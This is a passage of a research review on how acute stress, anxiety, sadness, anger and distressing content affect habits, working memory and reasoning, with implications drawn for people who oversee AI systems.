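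In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) gave this test to students at Ruhr University Bochum. One group went through the SECPT, the ice-water test in front of a camera, and the other held a hand in warm water. Twenty minutes later, when cortisol was near its peak, both groups started 225 learning trials, which took about half an hour. On a juice trial, the better symbol brought juice half the time and peppermint tea a fifth of the time. The other symbol brought tea a fifth of the time and never juice. Both groups learned to prefer the better symbols at the same rate.

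In the first 15 test trials of each type, unstressed people still chose the symbol for the food they had not eaten and avoided the symbol for the food they had eaten. Stressed people chose the two symbols about equally often. Judging from the reported test statistic, the groups differed by about one standard deviation, roughly five times the average effect of stress on working memory.

Schwabe and Wolf recruited 80 students but analysed only 60. They left out 13 who turned out to dislike one of the foods and seven who never learned the task, five of whom were in the stress group. A more serious problem is that many stressed participants did not know which symbol led to which food. When asked at the end, 18 of the 31 unstressed participants could name all the links, but only 8 of the 29 stressed participants could. Someone who cannot remember which symbol brings juice cannot avoid juice even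 if they want to, so the stressed students may still have been pursuing their goals, but with poor information.

Schwabe and Wolf (2010), in *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, dealt with this problem by applying the stressor after learning. Participants learned the symbols and ate their fill, then put a hand in ice water or warm water, and took the test 25 minutes later. In the 51 people they analysed (of 68 recruited), the difference between the groups was again about one standard deviation. This time, stressed people remembered the links as well as the others did. They did not report being hungrier or liking the foods more, so increased appetite is an unlikely explanation. The effect lasted only for the first 15 trials of each type, after which everyone chose roughly at random, presumably because they had noticed the drinks had stopped.

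*Concurrent Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Shifts Instrumental Behavior* (Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues, 2010) tested which hormones were responsible by giving participants drugs instead of stressing them. Before the learning phase, participants took a placebo, 20 milligrams of cortisol, 20 milligrams of yohimbine (which raises noradrenaline in the brain), or both drugs. Neither they nor the experimenters knew who had taken what, an advantage over stress protocols. People who took a placebo or a single drug stopped choosing the unwanted food, while people who took both kept choosing it. Schwabe and colleagues concluded that the shift to habit requires cortisol and noradrenaline together.

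This would help explain why extra cortisol alone does not reproduce the effects of stress, but the evidence is slight. Each group had only 15 to 19 people, and the key statistic (F = 3.88) is right at the edge of the usual 5% threshold. The theory also doesn't fit well with the timing of the stress experiments. The tablets kept both hormones high at the same time, whereas participants in the 2010 stress experiment took the test 25 minutes after the stressor, when most of the noradrenaline surge would have passed.

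### Repeating the experiments

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both stress experiments as closely as they could. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and Lars Schwabe helped them recreate the original conditions. They analysed data from 80 people in the repeat of the 2009 experiment and 95 in the repeat of the 2010 one. The ice water raised blood pressure, cortisol and ratings of stress, as intended.

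Stressed and unstressed people then behaved alike, but the unstressed people also ignored the devaluation, choosing the symbol for the food they had just eaten about as readily as the symbol for the other food. Overeating may have made both foods less appealing. In the 2009 experiment, hunger fell from 64 to 35 on a 100-point scale. In the first replication it fell from 57 to 8, and people afterwards found the two drinks about equally pleasant, so they had little reason to prefer one symbol. Overeating cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second replication people rated the devalued drink about half a standard deviation lower than the other one and still did not favor the symbol for the drink they preferred.

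The test failed, so its result is not evidence that stress has no effect. Testing the hypothesis that stress makes goal-directed people act out of habit requires an unstressed group whose behaviour is goal-directed. If that group ignores the devaluation, there is no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt, and the two groups will look the same whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Smeets and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Models without the crucial effect predicted the data 37 times better than models with it in the first experiment, and about 156 times better in the second. Even these large ratios confirm only that the groups did not differ in a test that could not have separated them. Smeets and colleagues themselves call the critical test "inapt".

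Even so, the replications weaken the original claim. The 2009 and 2010 findings depended on unstressed people acting on the devaluation, but unstressed people did not do so in the replications, which used larger samples and nearly the same materials. The first replication also did not find the memory gap reported in 2009, and the devaluation problem cannot explain that failure. In that replication, 80% of stressed people and 78% of unstressed people could name all the links between symbols and foods.

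Buabang and colleagues (2023) used taste aversion to make people dislike a food, instead of feeding it to them until they were full. According to Smeets and colleagues' summary, stressed people remained sensitive to the food's change in value. Oliver Wolf, who co-wrote the original studies, was one of the researchers, so the result does not come from a rival group.

At least one recent experiment has found evidence that stress makes people fall back on habits. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, 58 people went through the TSST or a control procedure and then played a game as space traders. They offered cards to one of two alien tribes and earned points from the cards they received in return. At the beginning, middle and end of the game, the experimenters temporarily made one kind of card worthless, so that trading for it cost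 points. They tested at three points because experiments on rats suggested that the effect grows with training. When the more valuable card lost its worth, stressed people made the losing trade more and more often as the game went on, and by the end significantly more often than unstressed people.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a computer program to recognise the patterns that went with particular cards and tribes. By the end, stressed people's recordings contained less information about the outcome of a trade and more about the response. This fits well with the idea that stress makes people rely on habit. But the difference in choices appeared clearly at only one of the three test points, when the stressed group's cortisol had returned to the unstressed group's level. A slow after-effect of cortisol could produce that pattern, but so could chance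 in a sample of this size.

Instead of devaluation, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, used a habit-goal competition task, which sets a trained response against a deliberate one. Participants first learned which of two keys turned the screen blue and which turned it orange for each picture. For scissors, for example, the right key made blue and the left key orange, while for a tree the keys were reversed. Participants then underwent the stressor or its control version. Next, they had to press one fixed key for each picture, 98 times per picture, to win money or avoid losing it. Finally, the experimenters removed the money and asked for colours again. Someone who had pressed left for scissors 98 times now had to press right when asked for blue.

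The training created habits. Participants made more errors and responded more slowly when the trained key was the wrong one. When they could choose freely, they pressed the right-hand key 70% of the time for pictures with a trained right-hand response and 64% of the time for pictures with a trained left-hand one. Stress changed none of these measures in the 129 participants. About half of them did the experiment with the TSST and half with the MAST. The Bayes factors favoured no effect by about 5 to 1. The stressed group was slower overall, but it had already been slower before the stressor.

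This is evidence against an effect, because the habits were measurable and stress had room to strengthen them. A small effect is still possible. By a rough calculation, groups of this size cannot rule out a true difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, but they make an effect as large as the one in the two original experiments very unlikely, at least for this task. Timing does not obviously explain the discrepancy. The final phase began at least 40 minutes after the stressor, which is later than the test in the 2010 experiment but not later than the one in 2009.

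### Planning a route or repeating what paid

A separate group of studies uses the two-step task. Participants first choose between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, while B leads to the blue screen 70% of the time and the pink one otherwise. On the coloured screen they choose again and either win a reward or get nothing. The odds of winning change during the game.

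Suppose someone chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A person who repeats whatever won will choose A again. A person who plans will choose B, because it is more likely to lead back to blue. The table shows the pattern each approach predicts for the next choice.

| What just happened | Repeating what paid | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | same symbol | same symbol |
| Unusual route, win | same symbol | other symbol |
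| Usual route, no win | other symbol | other symbol |
| Unusual route, no win | other symbol | same symbol |

Researchers call planning "model-based", because it uses a mental model of which symbol leads where, and repetition "model-free". Most people do some of both. A common way to describe the mixture is

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × trained value

where w is a number between 0 and 1. The planned value of a symbol comes from the map of the task and the current odds on each screen. The trained value is a running score that goes up when choosing the symbol leads to a win and down when it does not.

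For example, if the best option on the pink screen wins 20% of the time and the best option on the blue screen wins 80%, the planned value of A is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. If A has also been lucky lately, its trained value might be 0.65, against 0.45 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Trained value | 0.65 | 0.45 |
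| Mixture with w = 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mixture with w = 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With w = 0.6 the person leans towards B, and with w = 0.3 towards A, which wins 38 times in 100 instead of 62. People do not always pick the symbol with the higher value, so researchers convert the difference into a probability:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of B − value of A)))

Here β measures how consistently the person follows the values. If β is 5, the probability of choosing B drops from 58% to 42% when w falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Researchers cannot observe w, so they estimate it by finding the w that makes a participant's series of choices most probable. A low w can mean weak planning or strong training, because w measures only the balance between them.

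Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013) gave people this task after a stressor. According to Zwosta and colleagues' summary, people whose cortisol rose more relied less on planning, but only if they had low working memory capacity. *Trait impulsivity and acute stress interact to influence choice and decision speed*, a later analysis of the same data, called the loss of planning under stress "a now established finding", which was too confident. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, Park, Lee and Chey (2017) object that Otto and colleagues had linked planning to cortisol response but had not shown an effect of the stressor itself.

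Radenbach and colleagues (2015) tested the same people with and without stress. Acute stress shifted people away from planning only in combination with chronic stress. People with a strong cortisol response relied more on trained values even in the session without a stressor. A strong cortisol response may therefore be typical of people who plan less, and the hormone need not cause the difference.

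Park and colleagues tested 56 students and analysed 52. They changed the task so that the better screen switched back and forth without notice, because simulations had shown that planning earns hardly more points than repetition in the original version. A stressed person who stops planning in that version loses almost nothing and may just be saving effort. In the new version, people who had been through the SECPT won fewer points (p = 0.015) and chose the better first symbol less often (p = 0.006). This is one of the few results in this area in which stress made decisions worse by the task's own standard.

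The explanation is less clear. Park and colleagues conclude that stress strengthened trained responses after a failure and left planning intact. But in the raw choices, the pattern that marks planning in the table above was weaker under stress (p = 0.004), while the pattern that marks repetition did not change (p = 0.81). In the fitted model, unstressed people tended to stay with their first symbol even after winning nothing, and stressed people did not. Stressed people also learned more slowly, giving the latest result about half as much weight as unstressed people did. Dropping an option after one failure and learning slowly may well make people do badly, but it is almost the opposite of what the stressed students did in 2009, when they kept clicking on the symbol for a food they no longer wanted.

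A small brain-scanning study, *Goal-directed and habitual decision making under stress in gambling disorder*, found no loss of planning under stress. In it, 22 people with a gambling disorder and 20 healthy people did a multistep task with and without stress. The patients planned as much as the healthy people, whether or not they were stressed. Zwosta and colleagues list the study among those in which stress did not impair planning in healthy people, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of 20.

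### Whether only some people are susceptible

Because the results are mixed, several researchers have proposed that stress promotes habits only in certain people. Besides Otto and colleagues, Quaedflieg and colleagues (2019) found more habitual responding after stress only in people with low working memory capacity. Smeets and colleagues (2019) used a task in which people must hold back responses that no longer earn anything, and found the effect only in people with a strong cortisol response.

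The working-memory explanation is plausible. Planning in the two-step task requires people to keep in mind where each choice tends to lead and the latest odds of reward. A small loss of working memory under stress might force people already at their limit to give up planning and repeat what was rewarded last time, while people with spare capacity could still plan. This also fits the finding that stress does more harm on tasks with a high memory load.

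The evidence that rising cortisol makes people fall back on habits is weaker. In the 2010 stress experiment, people whose cortisol rose more chose the unwanted food more often (r = 0.57), but with only 28 stressed people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.78. Zwosta and colleagues tested for the same relationship in a much larger group and found correlations between -0.05 and 0.05. They also found no difference in habits between the 51 cortisol responders in their stress group and the 58 unstressed people whose cortisol had stayed level. Scores on two chronic-stress questionnaires did not predict habits either, contrary to what Radenbach and colleagues reported.

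Proposals that the effect of stress on habits depends on a person's traits deserve suspicion because researchers often make them after finding no average effect. If four unrelated traits are each tested at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will seem to matter when none does. The proposed trait has also differed between laboratories. Working memory has the best support, with two positive results on different tasks, and Zwosta and colleagues could not test its role because they did not measure it. Still, suppose that stress strengthened habits by a full standard deviation in the half of people with less working memory and not at all in the rest. The average effect would then be half a standard deviation, which an experiment with 129 people has about an 80% chance of detecting. An effect that strong in half of people is therefore unlikely, but a weaker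 effect or a smaller susceptible group remains possible.

If working memory does matter, overseers would probably be less vulnerable than the average participant, since an AI developer would presumably choose people who reason well. The exception would be questions complicated enough to use up even a very able person's working memory.

### How far these habits are from habits of judgment

In outcome devaluation, researchers infer a habit when people keep choosing something that has lost its value. People also do this when they forget which symbol brings which outcome, as the 2009 experiment illustrates. They might do it, too, if they are not very full or are curious whether the machine still delivers chocolate milk. The supposed habit was new, as participants had practised for only half an hour, with 75 trials for each pair of symbols. They had a few seconds for each choice.

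The two-step task measures a different kind of "habit". People who rely on trained values don't use the task's structure to plan, but they still respond to results, because those values follow rewards closely and can change within a few trials. Someone can therefore plan poorly in this sense and still quickly give up an unrewarding choice. Results from the two kinds of task need not agree, so a study of one is weak support for a claim about the other.

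A person's habitual way of judging a question is even less like the habits tested in these experiments. An overseer may be inclined to trust confident prose, distrust long answers, or reject anything that mentions weapons. Such tendencies develop over years and depend on what a text means, whereas a laboratory habit links a key press to a picture. None of these experiments measured whether stress strengthens such tendencies. Other experiments have directly tested people's first intuitive answers to reasoning problems, which are closer to the overseer's situation.

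Zwosta and colleagues had people practise one response to a picture about a hundred times and then give a different one. The nearest match, though a rough one, is an overseer who has judged hundreds of answers by one rule and then has to apply another. In the experiment, the old response interfered for everyone, stressed or not. An overseer who has just changed guidelines should probably expect some errors even on a calm day, and the best available evidence gives little reason to expect many more after a shock.

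Unpleasant feelings may also lead to bad choices without involving habit. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, a critique of habit theories of addiction, reviews experiments in which hearing sad music, reading gloomy statements or giving a speech typically made drug users want the drug more. On this view, people who take a drug when in a bad mood are pursuing relief, which has become more attractive to them. An overseer who gives a hasty answer to get a horrible question off the screen would also be seeking relief. Reminding that person of the current guidelines would not help much, because they want to be finished.

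## Anxiety, sadness and anger as influences on reasoning

An overseer who reads a horrifying question may feel anxious, sad or angry with little change in cortisol, much as people do after an upsetting film. The feeling could still affect the answer. Psychologists have two main kinds of explanation for this, which Zahra calls load theories and information theories in the doctoral thesis *Mood, Emotive Content, and Reasoning*. In load theories, any strong feeling uses up mental capacity, so both good and bad moods should make reasoning worse. In information theories, a bad mood signals that something is wrong, so it should make people think harder than a good mood does.

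### Worry as a load on working memory

The best-developed load theory, attentional control theory, is about anxiety. The psychologist Michael Eysenck and his co-workers based it on an earlier theory about worry. Anxious people think about failing and its consequences. According to Eysenck (2007), these thoughts take up some of the attention and storage that working memory needs for the task. Worry also has an opposing effect, because people try harder in order to escape the unpleasant state.

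Anxious people may therefore give answers as good as anyone else's but need more time and effort to reach them. Eysenck distinguishes effectiveness (how good the answers are) from efficiency (how good they are relative to the effort spent), and expects anxiety to damage efficiency more. In the newer theory, anxiety also shifts attention away from a person's goals and towards whatever is conspicuous or threatening. It should therefore mainly impair the ability to ignore distractions and switch between tasks, especially demanding ones.

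Spalding and Nicholls (2021) explain in *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention* that researchers usually assume worry takes the form of silent inner speech. If so, worry should interfere most with tasks that involve words. This would be a problem for overseers, who mostly read and write.

### Remembering letters and positions while waiting for a shock

Threat-of-shock experiments are well suited to testing how anxiety affects reasoning, because the anxiety lasts throughout the task. When experimenters use a film or a speech to induce a feeling, it is often unclear how much of it remains during the task.

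Shackman, Sarinopoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Anxiety Selectively Disrupts Visuospatial Working Memory*, gave students two versions of the 3-back task with identical displays, in which a letter appeared in one of several positions on the screen. Students matched the letters in the verbal version and the positions in the spatial one. The threat of shock lowered accuracy on positions from 84.5% to 81.1% in one experiment and from 83.1% to 79.5% in another, a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations. Accuracy on letters barely changed (from 82.1% to 81.6%, and from 84.2% to 84.5%).

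This is the opposite of the effect expected from inner speech. Shackman and colleagues think that anxiety and spatial memory compete for the same regions in the right half of the brain. Of their 66 students, they excluded 11 who showed no physiological sign of anxiety, so their figures describe only people who reacted physically to the threat. Students who were more accurate when safe also lost more accuracy under threat (r = 0.32). Part of this correlation arises automatically, because a lucky score in the safe condition raises both a student's baseline and the apparent loss, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that threat would impair able overseers more.

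Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013), in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, also varied task difficulty. Their 24 participants did 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks with letters and with positions. Threat lowered accuracy on positions at every level. With letters, it lowered accuracy on the 1-back and 2-back. Accuracy on the letter 3-back was slightly higher under threat than in safety, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Response times did not differ, so people were not simply trading speed for accuracy.

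Vytal and colleagues argue that people can worry during an easy verbal task, but a hard one crowds the worry out. To support this, they measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden loud noise, a reflex that grows with anxiety, and found that threat increased blinking less as the tasks became harder. But this effect shrank about equally in the spatial task, where accuracy did not recover. To explain that, they have to add a second component of anxiety, a bodily readiness for danger, which competes with spatial attention however hard the task is. The account is plausible, but it relies on a three-way statistical interaction in 24 people (p < 0.04).

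Other results do not fit it well. In *Prefrontal inhibition of threat processing reduces working memory interference*, 18 people did a spatial task, and threat impaired their performance only when the load was low. In *Working Memory Load Attenuates Emotional Enhancement in Recognition Memory*, 21 people did about as well on an n-back task under threat as a separate group did without it. Both threats were fairly mild, judging by participants' ratings.

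The most awkward result comes from Bolton and Robinson (2017), in *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval*. They publicly registered the prediction that threat would impair performance on all four of their memory tasks, and tested 86 people. On a test of short-term memory for positions, participants got 73.8% right when they learned and recalled under threat, and about 69.3% when they were safe throughout. That gain is roughly as large as the loss Shackman and colleagues found. Threat did make people worse at learning faces (81.4% against 84.6%).

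| Study | People | Letters or words | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackman and colleagues | 55 | 3-back unchanged | 3-back worse |
| Vytal and colleagues | 24 | 1-back and 2-back worse, 3-back unchanged | worse at all three levels |
| *Prefrontal inhibition of threat processing* | 18 | – | worse at low load only |
| Bolton and Robinson | 84 to 86 | no clear change in recognition | memory span better |

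One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that anxiety interferes with updating, which the n-back requires, but not with storage, which is all a span task requires. Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013) made a similar suggestion in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of earlier shock experiments, because the threat of shock had left digit span intact. They also report that the threat did not impair planning.

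The verbal 3-back is the closest match to an overseer's work on a difficult written question, and neither experiment that tested it found that anxiety impaired performance. This conflicts with the pooled results on laboratory stress, in which stress did the most damage on high-load tasks. The conflict is hard to interpret because the two kinds of experiment differ in so many ways (a hostile jury, cortisol, the delay before testing). But there is little evidence that anxiety by itself makes hard verbal tasks much harder.

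### Anxious people and people made anxious

A much larger body of research compares people who say they are anxious with people who say they are not. Tim Moran's 2016 meta-analysis, the standard reference, covers 177 samples with 22,061 people. Anxious people scored about 0.33 standard deviations lower on working memory, equivalent to a correlation of about -0.16. Differences in anxiety are therefore associated with less than 3% of the variation in scores.

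The figure does not show how a sudden fright would affect someone. People with poor working memory may become anxious because they do badly on tests, and bad sleep or depression could cause both the anxiety and the poor memory. Moran described the experiments that induced anxiety without pooling their results, and concluded that anxiety goes with poorer performance whether people report it or experimenters induce it. However, *CPNE3 moderates the association between anxiety and working memory*, a genetic study, describes the same review as showing no consistent relationship for induced anxiety. Given the mixed shock results above, the genetic study's description seems more accurate.

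*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* comes closer to testing Eysenck's theory. Across 58 studies with 8,292 people, highly anxious people did worse than people with low anxiety by 0.58 standard deviations. As Eysenck would expect, the loss was in efficiency, not effectiveness, and it appeared in inhibition and switching and was larger under high load. The meta-analysis found no loss in updating, which is hard to reconcile with Moran's result, because the tasks he pooled included the n-back, which tests updating. The overall difference is also larger than it would be between typical people, because the meta-analysis compared the two ends of the anxiety scale.

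Direct tests have not supported the theory that anxiety works by using up working memory. If it did, an extra memory task should hurt anxious people more than calm ones. *Inhibitory attentional control in anxiety* tested how well people could stop themselves from looking at something, and found that the extra load did not make anxious people worse and that performance improved under it. The theory also predicts that a memory load should reproduce the effects of anxiety in calm people. Sarigiannidis, Kirk and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does Overloading Cognitive Resources Mimic the Impact of Anxiety on Temporal Cognition?*, using judgments of how long something lasts, which the threat of shock reliably alters. In three studies, a memory load did not alter them. Judging durations is very different from reasoning, but the result suggests that anxiety does something other than fill up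 working memory.

Studies of mathematics anxiety come closer to the overseer's work, because the questions themselves cause the discomfort. *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection* (Morsanyi, Busdraghi and Primi, 2014) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chocolate bar and a sweet cost €1.10 together, and the bar costs €1 more than the sweet. Most people want to say that the sweet costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bar costs €1.05.

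People who were more anxious about mathematics did worse on these problems. The correlation was -0.20 among both 328 psychology students and 184 secondary-school pupils. It remained after Morsanyi and colleagues adjusted for mathematical knowledge or school grades, so weaker mathematical ability does not fully explain it. General test anxiety had almost no relationship with the scores.

In a third experiment, 89 students solved eight such problems, choosing between the correct answer, the tempting one and an odd one. Some of them also had to remember a pattern of dots. The more anxious half got 2.33 right on average and the less anxious half 3.26, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Having to remember the dots also lowered scores equally in both halves.

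Anxious students spent about 17 seconds on each problem, compared with 23 for the others, and were less confident, whereas having to remember dots changed neither speed nor confidence. Anxious students may have wanted to get the problems over with, but hurrying does not obviously explain their mistakes, because among students without dots to remember, those who took longer did no better (r = 0.10).

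The anxious students were less confident than the calmer ones but judged their own work no more accurately. They expected 3.43 correct answers, about 1.1 too many, and the calmer students overestimated by the same amount. Asking distressed overseers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find their errors.

All of this evidence is correlational, because Morsanyi and colleagues measured anxiety rather than inducing it. They point out that the dots made people reason worse without making them more anxious, which is some evidence that poor reasoning does not cause the anxiety. A third factor could still cause both the anxiety and the poor reasoning.

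### Whether sadness makes people more careful

In the best-known information theory, the social psychologist Norbert Schwarz proposed that people treat their feelings as evidence about their situation. They take feeling fine as a sign that the situation is probably safe and their usual shortcuts will do, and feeling low as a sign that something may be wrong and they should attend to the details. They can draw these conclusions without noticing, and can be mistaken, for instance when the low mood comes from the weather.

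The social psychologist Joseph Forgas has argued for decades that mild sadness is useful. His chapter *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (2014) argues that sadness triggers ways of thinking that suit demanding social situations. More recently, in *Affect and Gullibility*, he applied the argument to trust, proposing that a bad mood acts as a warning signal and makes people more cautious about what others tell them.

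Some experiments support him. *Mood effects on eyewitness memory* (Forgas, Laham and Vargas, 2005) reports three that exposed witnesses to misleading information about an event they had seen. Witnesses in a bad mood were less likely to absorb the false details into their memories, and those in a good mood were more likely to. They did not notice their mood's influence. An overseer who resists a false detail in an AI system's answer is doing something similar.

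In other experiments on witnesses, reported in *Eyewitness memory*, people in a bad mood while recalling an ordinary event remembered fewer correct details than people in a neutral mood. A bad mood while watching the event made no difference if they were in a neutral mood when they recalled it. Both sets of results could be right, because someone who doubts everything rejects more true statements as well as more false ones, so more caution need not mean more accuracy. This matters for an overseer, who has to accept good answers as well as reject bad ones.

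Thinking harder can increase a bias. Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000), in *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, studied anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just considered to pull their estimates towards it. For example, people who first consider whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres then give higher estimates of its length than people who start from 500. Bodenhausen and colleagues adopted the explanation that people ask themselves whether the anchor could be right and recall facts that fit it, which then shape their estimate. On this account, thorough thinkers recall more of these facts. Sad people were more susceptible to anchoring than people in a neutral mood, and so less accurate, possibly because sadness made them more thorough, as Schwarz's theory implies.

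More recent evidence is mostly against the idea that sadness improves thinking. Two studies had reported that people who felt worse stored images in working memory more precisely. Souza, Thaler and colleagues (2021) failed to replicate this in seven studies, reported in *No evidence that self-rated negative emotion boosts visual working memory precision*. Ridout (2023) induced sadness in two studies and found that the sadder people became, the fewer useful solutions they thought of for social problems. They also produced fewer words beginning with a given letter, a common test of executive function, and this decline statistically accounted for the loss in problem solving, as a load theory predicts.

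The narrower claim that mild sadness makes people harder to mislead still has support. Most of it comes from Forgas and his co-workers, and large independent replications would make the claim more convincing. Even if the claim is true, it may not matter much for overseers. *Sadness as information* (Mancini, 2026) describes Forgas's model, in which people rely on their mood mainly when they have little motivation or little capacity to spare. An overseer with clear instructions and plenty of time should therefore rely on mood less than a student filling in a questionnaire for course credit.

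### Bad moods and upsetting subject matter

In the review *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham distinguishes integral feelings, which come from the thing being judged, from incidental feelings, which come from something else. An overseer upset by a question has an integral feeling while answering it, but if the feeling lasts, it is incidental to the next question. Most mood experiments study incidental feelings.

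Several studies of emotion and reasoning use the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and learn that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

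Oaksford and colleagues (1996) put people in a good, bad or neutral mood and then gave them this type of task. According to *Reasoning about emotional and neutral materials*, by Isabelle Blanchette and Anne Richards, people in a good or bad mood gave fewer correct answers than the neutral group. This result supports a load theory, because a bad mood should have helped if it prompted careful thought.

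Jung and colleagues (2014), in *How emotions affect logical reasoning*, changed people's mood by telling them that they had done very well, badly or about average on an intelligence test. The neutral group, who were told they had done about average, then reasoned best, followed by those told they had done very well and then those told they had done badly. Mood may not fully explain the last group's result, since people told they had done badly might also stop trying.

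Milder mood inductions have smaller effects. When experimenters showed people a picture just before each logic problem, accuracy was 63% after pleasant pictures, 64% after unpleasant ones and 70% after neutral ones. This matches the pattern Oaksford and colleagues found, but the differences were not statistically significant.

To study upsetting subject matter, researchers keep the logic of a problem the same and change what it is about. Many use syllogisms, arguments in which two statements are supposed to establish a third. Here is one in two wordings:

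| Neutral | Upsetting |
|---|---|
| All the chairs in the hall came from the warehouse. | All the hostages who died came from the village. |
| Some of the furniture from the warehouse had woodworm. | Some of the people from the village had small children. |
| So some of the chairs in the hall had woodworm. | So some of the hostages who died had small children. |

Neither conclusion follows, because the woodworm may have been only in the tables and the parents may all have survived. A reader who pictures the hostages might still accept the second conclusion because it is terrible and easy to imagine.

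Blanchette and Richards found that people reasoned less logically about emotional statements than about neutral ones. Because emotional statements also differ in other ways, such as familiarity and believability, the researchers repeatedly paired neutral words with emotional pictures until the words themselves aroused feeling. People still reasoned worse with these words than with words that had stayed neutral. *Incidental emotions have a greater impact on the logicality of less proficient reasoners* (2017) used the same method and found that emotion impaired reasoning more in people who reasoned less well to begin with. This is mildly reassuring about overseers, if AI developers choose them for their reasoning.

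An emotional picture unrelated to the problem can only distract, but emotion that comes from the subject itself can have a different effect when the subject matters to the person. War veterans reasoned more logically about combat than about neutral topics when the syllogisms had the same structure, though their familiarity with combat may explain part of the advantage. Across 165 studies with 7,433 people, emotional material made a negligible difference to how much people could hold in mind.

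An upsetting question may therefore do more harm to later answers, where the distress is only a distraction, than to the answer it asks for. No experiment in this group compared the two cases in the same people, so this is an inference from separate studies, but it would be easy to check.

### Fear, disgust and anger

Unpleasant emotions differ in their effects on reasoning, but the evidence supports some claims about these differences better than others. One influential theory holds that frightened people see events as uncertain and beyond their control and so overestimate risks, while angry people feel certain and in control and underestimate them. Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, repeated three of the original studies with 780 Americans. People prone to anger or fear differed as predicted in their general optimism about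 risks and in their optimism about positive and ambiguous events. They did not differ as predicted in their optimism about negative events or in their willingness to take risks. An overseer judging how much harm an answer could do is thinking about negative events, where the theory's prediction was not supported. These studies measured people's usual temperament and did not make anyone frightened or angry.

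*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that the apparent tendency of disgust to make moral judgments harsher disappears (d = -0.01) after a correction for publication bias. The experiments it pooled induced disgust with something unrelated to the judgment, so the result does not cover an overseer who is disgusted by the question itself. It does suggest that this disgust would not make the overseer's verdicts on later questions noticeably harsher.

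The evidence on anger is more worrying. *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, 1994) reports three experiments. In the first, angry people relied more on stereotypes when judging others than sad people did, and sad people judged no differently from people in a neutral mood. In the other two, participants read arguments for unpopular positions, and angry people's agreement depended more on how credible the speaker was. This is a poor habit for an overseer, who has to judge an AI system's answer by its content, not by how authoritative it sounds.

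Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger increases susceptibility to misinformation*, used a design like that of Forgas's witness experiments. People saw an event and then received false details about it, and the experimenters made some of them angry between stages. Anger did not affect memory for the true details, but angry people accepted more of the false ones. They also made mistakes faster and with more confidence. Forgas and colleagues found that a bad mood protects witnesses from false details, so the effect of a distressing question may depend on whether it makes the overseer sad or angry.

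## Accuracy on problems and decisions that have a right answer

An overseer who approves an AI system's proof that contains a mistake is wrong, so the experiments most relevant to overseers are those in which the right answer is the same for everyone. There are few of them. Many experiments on stress and decisions instead measure preferences, such as how often stressed people choose a 50% chance of €25 over a certain €10. Someone who takes the €10 gives up €2.50 on average, but they may simply prefer a safe sum. If stress made people gamble more, it would change their choices without necessarily making them worse.

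### Packing a knapsack against the clock

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*. They gave 42 people, mostly students, a puzzle called the knapsack problem. Participants saw eight items, each with a weight and a value, plus a weight limit and a target value. They had to say whether any selection of the items reached the target without going over the limit.

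A smaller example with four items shows what this involves. The limit is 12 kg and the target is $22.

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 6 kg | $12 |
| Radio | 5 kg | $9 |
| Clock | 4 kg | $8 |
| Vase | 3 kg | $5 |

The answer is yes, because the radio, clock and vase weigh exactly 12 kg and are worth exactly $22. Most people would start with the lamp because it is worth the most, but no selection that includes it works. The lamp and the radio weigh 11 kg and are worth $21, which is a dollar short. The lamp and the clock are worth $20, and adding the vase takes the weight to 13 kg, which is over the limit.

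If the target were $23, the answer would be no, but it would take longer to be sure, because you would have to rule out every selection instead of finding one that works. Four items allow 16 selections (counting the empty one), and eight allow 256.

Doroc and colleagues measured how hard each problem was by the gap between the target and the best achievable value, divided by the total value of all the items. Problems with a small gap are hard because many selections nearly work. In the example, the best achievable value is $22 and the items are worth $34 together. A target of $23 gives a gap of 1/34, or about 0.03, which is typical of the hard problems. A target of $18 gives about 0.12, slightly easier than the easy ones.

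Each participant went through the TSST in one laboratory session and a placebo version in another, usually a few days apart. Half had the stressful session first. After each procedure they worked on 72 problems over about an hour, with up to 40 seconds each, and earned 0.70 Australian dollars for every right answer. They could not move or mark anything on the screen, so they had to add up weights and values in their heads.

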